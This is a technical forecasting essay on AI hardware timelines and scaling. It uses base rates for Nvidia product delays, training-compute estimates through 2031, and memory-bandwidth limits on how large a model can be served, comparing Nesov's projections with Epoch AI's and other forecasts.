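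At its Washington conference in December, Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy, which is a different product from the delayed Kyber rack. *Nvidia debuts space supercomputer amid scrutiny of Jensen Huang* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes it as a redesigned Rubin NVL72 rack for data centers in orbit, which Nvidia says will launch in 2027. *英伟达在华盛顿GTC发布多项突破* (杨, 2026) reports that it has 72 Rubin packages. A question about whether "a Kyber system" will ship in 2027 could therefore resolve "yes" even if the delayed rack does not ship that year.

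SemiAnalysis is probably right about the delay. It named the faulty part and the reason customers rejected the fallback. Nvidia could have refuted the claim by repeating a date for the rack, but it doesn't appear to have done so in the five months since. Most of the news coverage goes back to one SemiAnalysis thread, however, so it counts as a single source. Tu (2026), in *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact*, did consult other sources in Taiwan's supply chain, who said the problem was unlikely to change Nvidia's chip roadmap. That fits SemiAnalysis' account of a late rack and would leave the chips on schedule.

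SpaceX's Kessel system may provide the next useful evidence. SemiAnalysis reports that it replaces the cables of a 72-package Rubin rack with an 84-layer midplane. If manufacturers can produce that board in quantity, Kyber's larger midplane becomes more plausible for 2028.

### Rubin's arrival

A new Nvidia system can also arrive on schedule, as Rubin did. In March 2025 Nvidia planned it for the second half of 2026. A year later, Hardwareluxx reported that server makers expected it in the fourth quarter, and in July 2026 The News International reported that shipments to eight cloud customers would start in the fall. Nvidia recorded nearly $20 billion of Rubin revenue by 25 October, so volume shipments came slightly earlier than the server makers had expected.

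This was easier because Rubin used an existing rack and Nvidia lowered the memory bandwidth in September. Nvidia might have met the original bandwidth figure by shipping later. A forecaster should therefore not treat a chip's date and specification as independent, since a chipmaker under pressure can meet one by compromising on the other. Rubin Ultra could likewise arrive in 2027, but in a smaller rack and with less memory than Nvidia announced.

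### Building a base rate

Reference class forecasting starts from the outcomes of similar past projects instead of the details of the current one. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the idea in 1979, after finding that people who plan a project from its own details tend to underestimate how long it will take. The forecaster chooses a class of comparable projects, records how late each one was, and starts from the distribution of those delays. The forecaster then adjusts for what is special about the current project.

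| System | Planned for | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | Third quarter of 2022 | October 2022 |
| Nvidia H200 | Second quarter of 2024 | On time |
| Nvidia Blackwell | Late 2024 | First production shipments in the quarter to January 2025 |
| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra | Second half of 2025 | On time |
| Nvidia Rubin | Second half of 2026 | On time |
| Nvidia Rubin CPX | End of 2026 | Gone from the roadmap by March 2026 |
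| Intel's 10 nm manufacturing process | 2016 | Volume production in 2019 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography | Mid-2000s | Volume production from 2018–2019 |
| First exascale computer | 2018 | 2022 |

EUV lithography uses light of a very short wavelength to print the finest patterns on a chip. An exascale computer performs at least 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in the 64-bit format that scientific simulations use.

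People remember the projects in the last three rows because they were late. A base rate built from those alone would predict that every project will be at least three years late. It is also common to be too optimistic by relying on lists of what shipped, which leave out canceled products such as Rubin CPX, which was on Nvidia's plans for only about half a year.

Famous delays may also share a cause. The US Department of Energy planned a supercomputer called Aurora for 2018, using Intel processors made on the 10 nm process. Intel canceled those processors, the department ordered a larger machine instead, and Aurora passed 10¹⁸ FLOP/s only in 2024, two years after Frontier, built with AMD processors, became the first officially ranked exascale computer. Treating the delays to Intel's process and to Aurora as separate cases would partly count the same problem twice.

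The best protection against selective memory is to write down which cases will count before looking up any outcomes. For forecasting Feynman's arrival, a good rule would be "every data-center accelerator for which Nvidia has published a date since 2022". The six Nvidia rows in the table are the main examples, not a complete list.

The rule also has to define which event counts as arrival, because hardware can be about on time as a chip and some months late as a rack, as Nvidia's Blackwell was. In August 2024 the press reported a design flaw that would delay the chip by three months or more. Nvidia corrected the masks (the templates used to print the chip) and still reported $11 billion of Blackwell revenue for the quarter to January 2025. But it did not say until May 2025 that its largest cloud customers were each installing nearly 1,000 of the 72-package racks a week.

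Five of the six Nvidia products were on time, none was late and one was dropped, judging by first production shipments and allowing the H100 an extra month. Six cases are too few to conclude that products are never late. A standard correction is to add one to each count, which gives 6/9, 1/9 and 2/9, or 67% on time, 11% late and 22% dropped.

These numbers are probably too optimistic for Feynman. Nvidia published the dates in the table about 4 to 18 months ahead, but it published Feynman's date almost three years before the start of 2028. Plans that far out change more often. In 2013 Nvidia's roadmap listed Volta as the architecture after Maxwell, with memory stacked beside the processor. A year later Nvidia put a new architecture, Pascal, in Volta's place. Pascal brought the stacked memory to market in 2016 and Volta followed in 2017, so a question about when Volta would arrive would have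 had a different answer from one about when stacked memory would arrive.

### Three branches

A simple model of arrival has three outcomes: the system arrives on time, arrives late, or never arrives because its maker cancels or replaces it. A single average delay can't represent the third outcome. The table applies the model to the Feynman chip in any rack and to the system of eight linked Kyber racks that Nesov uses for serving, both of which Nvidia has announced for 2028. All the probabilities are illustrative.

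| First production shipments | Feynman in any rack | Eight linked Kyber racks |
|---|---|---|
| On time, by the end of 2028 | 60% | 20% |
| Late, in 2029 | 20% | 30% |
| Late, in 2030 or after | 10% | 25% |
| Never, canceled or replaced | 10% | 25% |

The chip's on-time probability is slightly below the 67% base rate because of the long lead time and the stacked compute dies, which Nvidia has not used in a GPU before. Some probability also moves from "dropped" to "late" because Feynman is the center of Nvidia's 2028 plans, so Nvidia is less likely to abandon it than a side product like Rubin CPX. Rubin HPC, also due in 2028, could reasonably get a higher on-time probability because it belongs to an architecture that Nvidia already ships.

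The eight-rack system needs more things to go right, because both Kyber and the optical links between racks have to work. SemiAnalysis does not expect a production-ready switch with built-in optics before the Feynman generation, which leaves no room for a further slip. But Nvidia has signed agreements to expand manufacturing capacity for the optical parts 15-fold by mid-2027, so it clearly intends to build such systems in quantity.

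In a simulation, each trial first draws a branch. If the branch is "late", the trial then draws a delay from a long-tailed distribution, because a few delays last for years. If the branch is "canceled or replaced", the trial should use the hardware that customers would buy instead, such as Feynman in a smaller rack. The forecast would be too optimistic if it left these trials out, and too pessimistic if it set their hardware to zero.

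The trial then adds the later intervals. Suppose, again for illustration, that a system which ships on time has a 75% chance of being available in sufficient numbers by the end of 2029. The probability of having enough by then is 0.6 × 0.75, or 45%, for Feynman chips and 0.2 × 0.75, or 15%, for the eight-rack system. Systems that first ship in 2029 could add a little to both probabilities. Nesov's schedule treats each date as certain, so his 2029 estimate doesn't show how much it depends on a system that may not be available by then.

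A forecaster can also use the branches to revise the forecast when a deadline passes. If Feynman has not shipped by the end of 2028, the forecaster drops the first row and scales up the other three proportionally so that they total 100%. The chance of shipments in 2029 becomes 20/40, or 50%, and the chance that the chip never ships rises from 10% to 25%. If the eight-rack system misses its deadline, the chance of cancellation or replacement rises only from 25% to 31%. This change is smaller because the original forecast gave the system just a 20% chance of being on time, so a delay was already likely.

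## From hardware to training compute

Once a forecaster has estimated a chip's speed and arrival date, the training compute of a run is a single multiplication:

training compute = power × dies per gigawatt × FLOP/s per die × utilization × seconds

"Power" is the IT power of the chips used in the run, not of the company's whole fleet. For the largest model of 2029, Nesov assumes 5 GW of Rubin at 580,000 dies per gigawatt, or 2.9 million dies. Nvidia rates each die at 8.75 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in FP8, for a total of 2.5 × 10²² FLOP/s. At 40% utilization, the run achieves 1.0 × 10²² FLOP/s, or 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP over three months (7.9 million seconds).

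Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B provides a check on the 40% utilization figure. According to Epoch AI's 2024 study of what might limit AI training by 2030, the run used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s over 72 days. An H100 is rated at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in a 16-bit format, so the cluster could have done about 10²⁶ FLOP in that time at full speed, and its utilization was about 40%. Nesov's run would have 180 times as many dies and would use FP8, which speeds up the arithmetic but not the network between chips, so its utilization could easily be lower.

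The number format matters more. Nesov assumes FP8 because Rubin is 4.4 times as fast in FP8 as in BF16, and Epoch AI also expected a switch to 8-bit training by 2030. If developers kept their largest runs in BF16, the same 5 GW would produce only 1.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A forecaster who starts from a site's total power should first divide it by about 1.2, Epoch AI's ratio of total to IT power for AI data centers.

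### Nesov's series to 2031

Nesov uses 40% and three months for every year and changes only the power and the chip. The shares in the table are calculated from his figures by dividing the power of the run by the power of the company's fleet at the end of the previous year.

| Model of | Power for the run | Share of the fleet | Chip | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.3 GW | 15–30% | H100 or Amazon's Trainium 2 Ultra | 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
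| 2027 | 1 GW | 25–33% | Blackwell or Trainium 2 Ultra | 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 2028 | 3 GW | 30% | Blackwell | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| 2029 | 5 GW | 29% | Rubin | 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| 2030 | 7 GW | 25% | Rubin | 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| 2031 | 11 GW | 28% | Feynman | 2.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

Training compute grows about 170-fold over the five years. Power accounts for a factor of 37 and better chips for the remaining 4.6, so a forecaster's time is better spent on the size of the fleet than on chip specifications. Most of the gain from chips comes from the move from Blackwell to Rubin. Nesov had to assume Feynman's speed, but this affects only the last row.

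Nesov's 2030 figure understates growth because it is rounded down. Under his assumptions, seven gigawatts of Rubin would give 1.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is 1.4x the 2029 figure rather than the 1.25x implied by the rounded number.

### From compute to active parameters

Training takes about six FLOP per active parameter per token, two to process the token and four to work out how the parameters should change. A developer can spend a given amount of compute on more parameters or more tokens, and experiments suggest that one ratio between them gives the best model. With that ratio,

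active parameters = √(training compute ÷ (6 × tokens per parameter)).

Nesov starts from 40 tokens per parameter, which he takes from Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 405B. That model is dense, meaning it uses all its parameters for every token. A January 2025 paper on mixture-of-experts models suggests the best ratio is three times higher at 8x sparsity and six times higher at 30x, so he uses 120 and 240.

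For 2028, 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP at 240 tokens per parameter gives 3.7 trillion active parameters and about 900 trillion tokens. But Nesov assumes that only 200 trillion unique tokens exist, a shortfall of 4.5x. His rule is to split the shortfall equally between a larger model and repeated data, so the model is √4.5, or 2.1, times larger and is trained on the same text 2.1 times. It then has 7.9 trillion active parameters and, at 30x sparsity, 240 trillion total parameters.

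The rule has weak support. Nesov cites a May 2026 paper that he says can only "vaguely" be taken to suggest it. If the developer covered the whole shortfall by repeating text, the model would have about 110 trillion total parameters and would be trained on the text 4.5 times. Covering it entirely with a larger model would bring the total to 500 trillion. The rule uses the midpoint of these extremes on a logarithmic scale.

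Combining the two steps gives one formula for any year in which data is short:

active parameters = (training compute ÷ 6)^¾ ÷ (tokens per parameter^¼ × unique tokens^½)

This isn't in Nesov's post, but it reproduces his figures from 2027 onward to within about 3%. It implies that doubling training compute raises the number of active parameters by 68%, compared with 41% if data were plentiful. Doubling the supply of unique text lowers the number by 29%, and doubling the best ratio of tokens to parameters lowers it by 16%.

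| Model of | Active parameters | Times the text is read | Sparsity | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.3 trillion | Less than once | 8x | 10 trillion |
| 2027 | 3.8 trillion | 1.3 | 8x | 30 trillion |
| 2028 | 7.9 trillion | 2.1 | 30x | 240 trillion |
| 2029 | 22 trillion | 2.9 | 30x | 650 trillion |
| 2030 | 26 trillion | 3.1 | 30x | 790 trillion |
| 2031 | 48 trillion | 3.9 | 30x | 1,400 trillion |

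In Nesov's forecast, total model size grows 24-fold from 2026 to 2028, while training compute grows only 15-fold. Active parameters rise sixfold, and the rest of the growth in total size comes from the move to 30x sparsity, which Nesov expects once Kyber racks provide enough memory. At 8x sparsity, the 2028 model would have about 75 trillion total parameters.

### Objections from Nesov's readers

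One reader objected to the fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. Nesov's approach resembles the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula developed at around 10²¹ FLOP that relates a model's error to its size and its training data. The reader preferred a newer law, Farseer, in which the best ratio rises with training compute. Nesov replied that Farseer's experiments stop at 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and that he relies on measured ratios, not on either formula. He admitted that he expects the ratio to stay roughly stable "merely on priors". The reader answered that Chinchilla explains 99.17% of the variance in Farseer's data but is systematically off at both ends of the range.

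The reader may well be right, since even the Llama measurement that Nesov uses comes from a run with 1/500 of the compute he expects in 2028. But because data is already scarce, doubling the ratio would only reduce his estimate for the 2028 model from 240 to about 200 trillion parameters.

The argument about sparsity matters more, because total size is nearly proportional to it. Chinese developers have released very sparse models with few active parameters, and the same reader expected leading American companies to do the same. Nesov replied that the Chinese models have to fit into older servers that hold about a trillion parameters, and that their developers lack the compute to train models with more active parameters. He argued that a less sparse model is better at a fixed total size. Higher sparsity helps when training compute rather than memory is the limit, but it also increases the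 need for data. The reader found this "quite convincing" and became more open to lower sparsity in the largest models.

Nesov bases his case for 30x partly on the January 2025 paper, in which greater sparsity keeps helping as long as data is unlimited. Another reader thought this might be trivial, because with infinite data any model could become a lookup table from questions to answers. That objection is a reason not to extrapolate far beyond the measurements at 8x and 30x, though it doesn't refute them.

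The supply of data may be the weakest input. Readers pointed out that nobody outside the companies knows how much data they have, especially if they collect code from their users, and that a model may learn less from a token of code than from a token of ordinary text. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens would be available by 2030, counting repeated use of the same data. Nesov's 2029 model would be trained on 580 trillion, close to the bottom of that range. With 1,000 trillion unique tokens instead of 200 trillion, it would have about 300 trillion parameters, less than half his estimate.

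Developers also deliberately depart from the best ratio to make a model cheaper to serve. *How To Update if Pre-Training is Dead*, a LessWrong discussion, describes two Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2, with 37 and 30 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens each. That is 400 to 500 tokens per parameter, about twice Nesov's figure.

### Three forecasts by other methods

Epoch AI's 2024 study started from the growth in training compute, which was about 4x a year. At that rate, the largest run would reach about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. To check whether anything would prevent that, Epoch AI estimated the supply of four inputs and the largest run each would allow.

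| Limit | Supply in 2030 | Largest run |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Power across linked US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Data | 400–20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP |
| Latency | — | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP |

Latency is a limit because training has to process batches of text one after another, and each batch takes a minimum time no matter how many chips share the work. Epoch AI concluded that 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was likely feasible and that power would probably be the binding constraint, followed by chips.

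The power calculation starts from Llama 3.1, which used 27 MW. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected chips to be four times as efficient by 2030, 8-bit training to double that, and runs to last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 GW. Nesov's estimate for a run of almost the same size is 11 GW because his run lasts three months instead of seven. The hardware he assumes does about 40% more computation per gigawatt per day than Epoch AI's. About half of that difference is because he counts IT power and Epoch AI counts the whole site.

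The assumptions about companies differ much more. Epoch AI expected all AI data centers in the United States to total about 30 GW in 2030. It assumed the largest company would have a third of that and use 80% of its share for one training run, or 8 GW. Nesov assumes a single company will have 40 GW at the end of 2030 but use only 28% of it for the run. The two forecasts are close partly because these differences offset each other.

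In 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, relied more directly on the trend. It extended growth of 4 to 5x a year to 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, then looked for strong reasons to expect a different result. The same extrapolation made in 2020 would have predicted the size of the largest training run of 2024 reasonably well. Epoch AI considered investment the main uncertainty, since the hardware would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

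Installed capacity also limits how long a trend in training compute can last, because runs can grow faster than capacity only until they use a large share of it. According to *AI in 2030*, the world's installed AI computing capacity was growing 2.3x a year, and a single leading run used about 2.5% of it. If one run could use at most 26% of capacity, as in Epoch AI's 2024 figures for the US, and training times don't increase, runs whose compute grows 4 to 5x a year would reach that share in three to four years, in late 2028 or 2029.

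Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, took a third approach for the scenario *AI 2027*. He began with chip production, then estimated the leading company's share of the world's AI compute and how much of that share would go into training. For example, the model Agent-1 trains from July 2025 to February 2026. The world has 18 million H100-equivalents, the company uses 9% of them, and 40% of those, about 650,000, train the model. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each and 30% utilization, eight months of training gives 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Agent-1's successor, Agent-2, reaches 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP by March 2027.

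Dean counts 16-bit operations, while Nesov counts FP8 operations, which the same chips do about twice as fast. Agent-2's training compute is therefore equivalent to 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP on Nesov's scale, almost seven times his figure for 2027. Training time accounts for a factor of four, because Agent-2 trains for a year and Nesov's model for three months. Dean also includes post-training, in which a developer improves a model's reasoning and behavior. Nesov counts only pretraining, the earlier and usually larger stage, in which the model learns to predict text.

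### How long a run can usefully last

A company that wants more training compute could simply train for longer. But the longer a run lasts, the earlier the company has to start it, with older chips and older methods. Suppose the release date is fixed, and chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate *g* per year. A run of *T* years is then worth

*T* × e^(−*gT*),

which is highest when *T* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve 3x a year and that hardware performance per dollar improves 1.35x. The rate *g* is then ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40, and the longest useful run is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI gives the same figure, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

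The training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020, and on that trend it would reach the limit around May 2027 (90% interval: August 2025 to September 2029). After that, growth in training compute would have to come from more or better chips. Dividing compute growth of 5x a year by the 1.4x from longer training leaves about 3.6x a year.

Run lengths may level off well before the limit. *AI in 2030* mentions reports that training runs for leading models have settled at around two months. This may be because a longer run has to start earlier. By the formula, an 8.6-month run does 2.9 times as many operations as a three-month run on the same chips, but is worth only about 1.5 times as much after allowing for the earlier start. Epoch AI notes that companies can also weaken the limit by adding new chips during a run. Nesov's three months seems a reasonable central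 assumption, with a range of two to nine months.

### How the forecasts have fared

The forecasts for 2030 can't be scored yet, but early evidence suggests that the largest training runs are growing more slowly than hardware. Epoch AI's summary of September 2026 still lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the record had grown 5x a year, it would have reached about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then.

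Developers may have made larger runs without disclosing them. Nesov thinks so, and guesses that Anthropic's Mythos 5 is one. Even his figure for 2026 is less than half what the trend implies. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still reported growth of 5x a year in November, but one flat year barely changes a rate fitted to six years of data.

OpenAI is the clearest case of a company that trained a model with less compute than it could have used. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each earlier version of GPT used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining to continue that pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5.

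Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI could gain more by spending compute on post-training than on pretraining. Until about September 2024, most developers spent 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. New methods for training models to reason then made post-training so effective that a model could match another with ten times as much pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's rough figures, spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now match the performance previously achieved with $200 million and $2 million. Applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments and time, and OpenAI faced pressure from competitors. Its spending on research compute still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

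This saving can't be repeated for long. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training would catch up with pretraining in eight months, and further growth would then require more total compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project's review of its own forecast, found that compute growth was mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run. The AI 2027 scenario had a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about twice the size of Grok 4's, finishing by May 2025. The team's best guess, with "extremely wide uncertainty", is that no leading company had made a run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's. Across all the predictions, the review estimates that events moved at 58–66% of the scenario's pace.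 The team now expects growth in training compute to slow.

Dean's forecast went wrong in the section on how companies would use their compute, which he called a best guess. He called his sections on chip production and on companies' shares informed forecasts, and his figure for the leading company's share has held up well. He gave it 9% of the world's AI compute for the second half of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI had 10–15% at the end of that year. OpenAI apparently had the chips but didn't put 40% of them into one model.

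### What a company could train and what it chooses to train

The gap between possible and actual runs is now large. The biggest known data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. At Nesov's 40% utilization, a three-month run on the whole site would give about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a 16-bit format, or nine times the compute of Grok 4. In FP8 it would give nearly 10²⁸. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is rising 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x, and that the record capacity of a single data center has doubled every seven months.

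Companies leave this capacity out of their largest run because they need it to serve users, run experiments and generate training data, and because a smaller run lets them release a model sooner. Safety concerns can also hold back a run. The Signal reported that OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run (a form of post-training) on hold in August 2026, after early evidence that its Astra model might have dangerous cyber abilities.

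The distinction also determines what would count against each forecast. Epoch AI's 2024 study covers what is feasible, not whether companies will want to invest hundreds of billions of dollars. If the largest run of 2030 is 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the study could still be right. *AI in 2030* predicts what companies will do if trends continue, so the same outcome would count against it. Nesov's forecast mixes the two. His fleet sizes describe what a company will own, but the share of the fleet used for one run, roughly 30%, is a guess about what the company will decide.

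A better forecast would separately state the share of its fleet that the company is likely to use for the run. The forecaster first calculates the run that the whole fleet could support, then multiplies it by that share, and gives a range for each. Past runs are the best guide to the share. For example, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 160,000 H100s for three months at 40% utilization. That is about 16% of the million H100-equivalents that Dean expected the leading company to have on average in 2025. Nesov assumes a share of 25–33% from 2027 onward.

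Evidence on fleets has improved. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute that five leading developers use for research, training and inference. Evidence on individual training runs is still poor. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* estimated the training compute of some undisclosed language models from their benchmark scores. This method has become less reliable because post-training can give a model the scores of one with ten times its pretraining compute.

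The range for the fraction should extend upward too, because a company that has been training well below its capacity can start a much larger run without waiting for new chips. Epoch AI made this point about GPT-5, arguing that training compute could later jump because data-center construction had continued while the largest runs had not grown.

Suppose the company in Nesov's 2029 case uses only a third of the compute he expects. Active parameters would fall by a factor of 3^¾, or 2.3, and the model would have about 285 trillion parameters instead of 650 trillion. On Nesov's figures, Rubin Ultra racks could serve a model of that size, so the forecast would no longer depend on when Feynman arrives.

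## From hardware to the largest model that can be served

A company can train a model that is too slow to sell, because training time depends mostly on how much arithmetic the chips can do, while how fast the finished model generates text depends mostly on how fast the chips can read memory. For each year, Nesov therefore calculates the largest model that the available racks could serve at a useful speed and the model that training compute would support, and he forecasts the smaller of the two.

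### Why memory limits the speed of writing

A language model generates one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so the hardware has to read the model's weights from HBM again for every new token. Operators group many users' requests into a batch so that the chip reads each weight once and uses it for all of them.

Even so, the arithmetic units are idle much of the time. One request needs about two operations per parameter, or four per byte of FP4 weights. A Rubin package can do about 1,800 FP4 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so it would need a batch of about 450 requests to keep its arithmetic units busy. At 30x sparsity it would need about 30 times as many, because each expert then processes only one token in thirty. When the model reads a user's prompt, it can process all the tokens together, so arithmetic becomes the limit.

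The key-value cache also takes up memory. For each token in a conversation, the model stores two sets of numbers per layer, called keys and values, which it uses to process later tokens. Storing them avoids recalculating them at every step. The cache grows with the length of the conversation. Each user has a separate cache, so a bigger batch doesn't reduce the amount of cache that must be read per user.

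Inside a scale-up system, all the chips read their own parts of the model at the same time, so 72 packages finish in the time one package takes to read its part. If the model doesn't fit in one system, the operator can divide its layers among several in sequence, which engineers call a pipeline. Each token passes through the systems in order, and the next token of the same answer can't start until the previous one has left the last system, so every added system slows the answer down. Meanwhile, the other systems work on other users' requests, so total output falls much less than the speed each user sees.

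### Deriving the bound

Suppose a pipeline has *N* systems and each takes time *T* to read all of its HBM. Nesov assumes that weights fill half of the memory and the key-value cache the other half.

1. A request waits while each system reads its weights. That takes *T*/2 per system, or *NT*/2 for the whole pipeline.
2. Only one request in *N* is at a given system at any moment, so each system reads 1/*N* of its cache per pass. Over *N* systems, this adds up to *T*/2, however long the pipeline is.
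3. One pass through the pipeline therefore takes (*N* + 1)*T*/2.
4. The target is 80 tokens per second for each user, or 12.5 ms per token. Nesov assumes a threefold gain from speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. A pass may then take 37.5 ms.
5. So (*N* + 1)*T*/2 can be at most 37.5 ms, and *N* + 1 can be at most 75 ms divided by *T*. The forecaster rounds *N* down to a whole number of systems.

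In FP4, the pipeline holds one parameter per byte of HBM, because half the HBM goes to weights and each weight takes half a byte.

A GB200 rack, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, has about 14 TB of HBM and reads it in 24 ms. Dividing 75 by 24 gives 3.1, so *N* is 2, and two racks can hold about 27 trillion parameters. A pass takes 36 ms, which allows 83 tokens per second. A third rack would lengthen the pass to 48 ms and reduce the speed to about 62 tokens per second.

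For Rubin Ultra in Kyber racks, Nesov expects 110 TB per rack and a reading time of about 13 ms. Dividing 75 by 13 gives 5.8, so *N* is 4 and the ceiling is 442 trillion parameters.

More memory can lower the ceiling if bandwidth doesn't rise with it. The GB300 rack has 50% more memory than the GB200 but the same bandwidth, so *T* rises to 36 ms and only one rack fits within the time limit. Its ceiling is 20 trillion parameters, less than the GB200's 27 trillion.

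Rubin shows how much can depend on the rounding. When Nvidia cut Rubin's memory bandwidth in September 2026, *T* rose from 13 to 15 ms. Seventy-five divided by 15 is exactly 5, so four racks still meet the target, but with no margin. For the eight-package Rubin board, TechRadar lists old totals of 2.3 TB and 176 TB/s, which would have allowed four boards and about 9 trillion parameters. The new totals of 2 TB and 130 TB/s allow only three boards and 6 trillion parameters.

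### The two estimates year by year

The table lists the largest model that can be served beside the model that training compute would support. Sizes are in trillions of total parameters. Nesov assumes that customers have enough units of a system about a year after its release.

| Model of | Serving system | *T* | Systems in pipeline | Serving ceiling | Supported by training compute | Binding constraint |
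|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | H100 server | 20 ms | 2 | 1.3 | 1.4 at 8x sparsity | Both about equal |
| 2024 | H200 server | 30 ms | 1 | 1.1 | 4.2 at 8x | System size |
| 2025 | GB200 rack | 24 ms | 2 | 27 | 7.2 at 8x | Training compute |
| 2026 | GB300 rack | 36 ms | 1 | 20 | 10 at 8x | Training compute, at 8x |
| 2027 | Rubin rack | 13 ms (now 15) | 4 | 83 | 30 at 8x | Training compute, at 8x |
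| 2028 | Rubin Ultra in Kyber | 13 ms | 4 | 442 | 240 at 30x | Training compute |
| 2029 | Eight Kyber racks, first-year Feynman | 16 ms | 3 | 1,700 | 650 at 30x | Training compute |
| 2030 | Eight Kyber racks, second-year Feynman | 14 ms | 4 | 2,900 | 790 at 30x | Training compute |
| 2031 | At least as good as 2030 | — | — | At least 2,900 | 1,400 at 30x | Training compute |

Nesov concludes that system size limited models most in 2024, when the ideal model was about four times too large to serve well even at 8x sparsity. From 2028, training compute is the limit instead, even at 30x sparsity.

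The years in between are less clear than they look in the table, because the answer depends on how sparse a model the developer wants. At 30x sparsity, Nesov's method would give a 2026 model of about 30 trillion parameters, too large for either kind of Blackwell rack. His own figure for 2027 at 30x is 96 trillion, above the ceiling of 83 trillion. System size limits sparsity in both years. This matters because, by his reading of the research, going from 8x to 30x is worth about as much as doubling the training compute.

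It also exaggerates the jump that follows. Nesov considers only two sparsity levels, but a 2027 model at about 25x sparsity would fit on Rubin racks and have around 80 trillion parameters. Growth from 2027 to 2028 would then be threefold instead of eightfold.

A system can't raise the ceiling on model size until it reaches customers. GPT-4.5 may have had about 7 trillion parameters, well within what two GB200 racks could serve, but OpenAI released it before it had those racks in quantity. Nesov calculates that a model that size would instead have needed five eight-chip B200 servers in a pipeline and would have run at 44 tokens per second at most. He adds that if GPT-4.5 was faster than that, it was probably smaller.

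Epoch AI has another explanation for the small models of 2024. After ChatGPT was released, demand probably far exceeded what providers had planned for, which gave developers more reason to keep models small and cheap to serve. If Epoch AI is right, larger racks alone wouldn't make models grow. Developers would also need users willing to pay for larger models.

The limited information about model sizes since then fits Nesov's account reasonably well. Elon Musk has said that xAI is training models of 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters, now that it has racks that can serve them. One outside estimate put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion, based on how many questions about obscure facts it answered correctly. But a later review found a scoring flaw and a batch of bad questions, and fixing them made the estimates for leading models much smaller. So there is still no firm check on the 2026 row.

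### Testing the assumptions

Between 2027 and 2031, the two estimates are closest in 2028, when the ceiling is 1.8 times the 240 trillion parameters that training compute would support. An error of a factor of two would therefore change which one limits model size. The next table varies one assumption at a time for that year. Nesov gives the first row and notes that FP8 would halve the ceiling. The other rows use his formula with a *T* of 13 ms, unless the changed assumption affects *T*.

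| Change to the 2028 case | Racks in pipeline | Ceiling, trillions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 442 |
| Weights take 30% of memory | 7 | 464 |
| Weights take 70% of memory | 3 | 464 |
| Weights in FP8 | 4 | 221 |
| Speculative decoding gives a twofold gain | 2 | 221 |
| Target of 40 tokens per second | 10 | 1,106 |
| Target of 160 tokens per second | 1 | 111 |
| 16-layer memory stacks, 1 TB per package | 3 | 442 |
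| Rubin Ultra only in 72-package racks | 4 | 221 |
| 192 GB per package, using the same kind of stack | 4 | 111 |

The share of memory used for weights matters little here. If *w* is that share, one pass takes *NwT* + (1 − *w*)*T*. With a smaller share, each rack holds fewer weights but reads them faster, so the pipeline can be longer. Nesov calls the even split a rule of thumb for efficient serving. A larger batch would still lower the cost per token if weights took up much more memory than the cache, and reading the cache would dominate the cost if they took up much less. The split matters more for older racks because *N* is small. With weights at either 30% or 70% of memory, the GB200 ceiling falls from 27 trillion parameters to less than 20 trillion.

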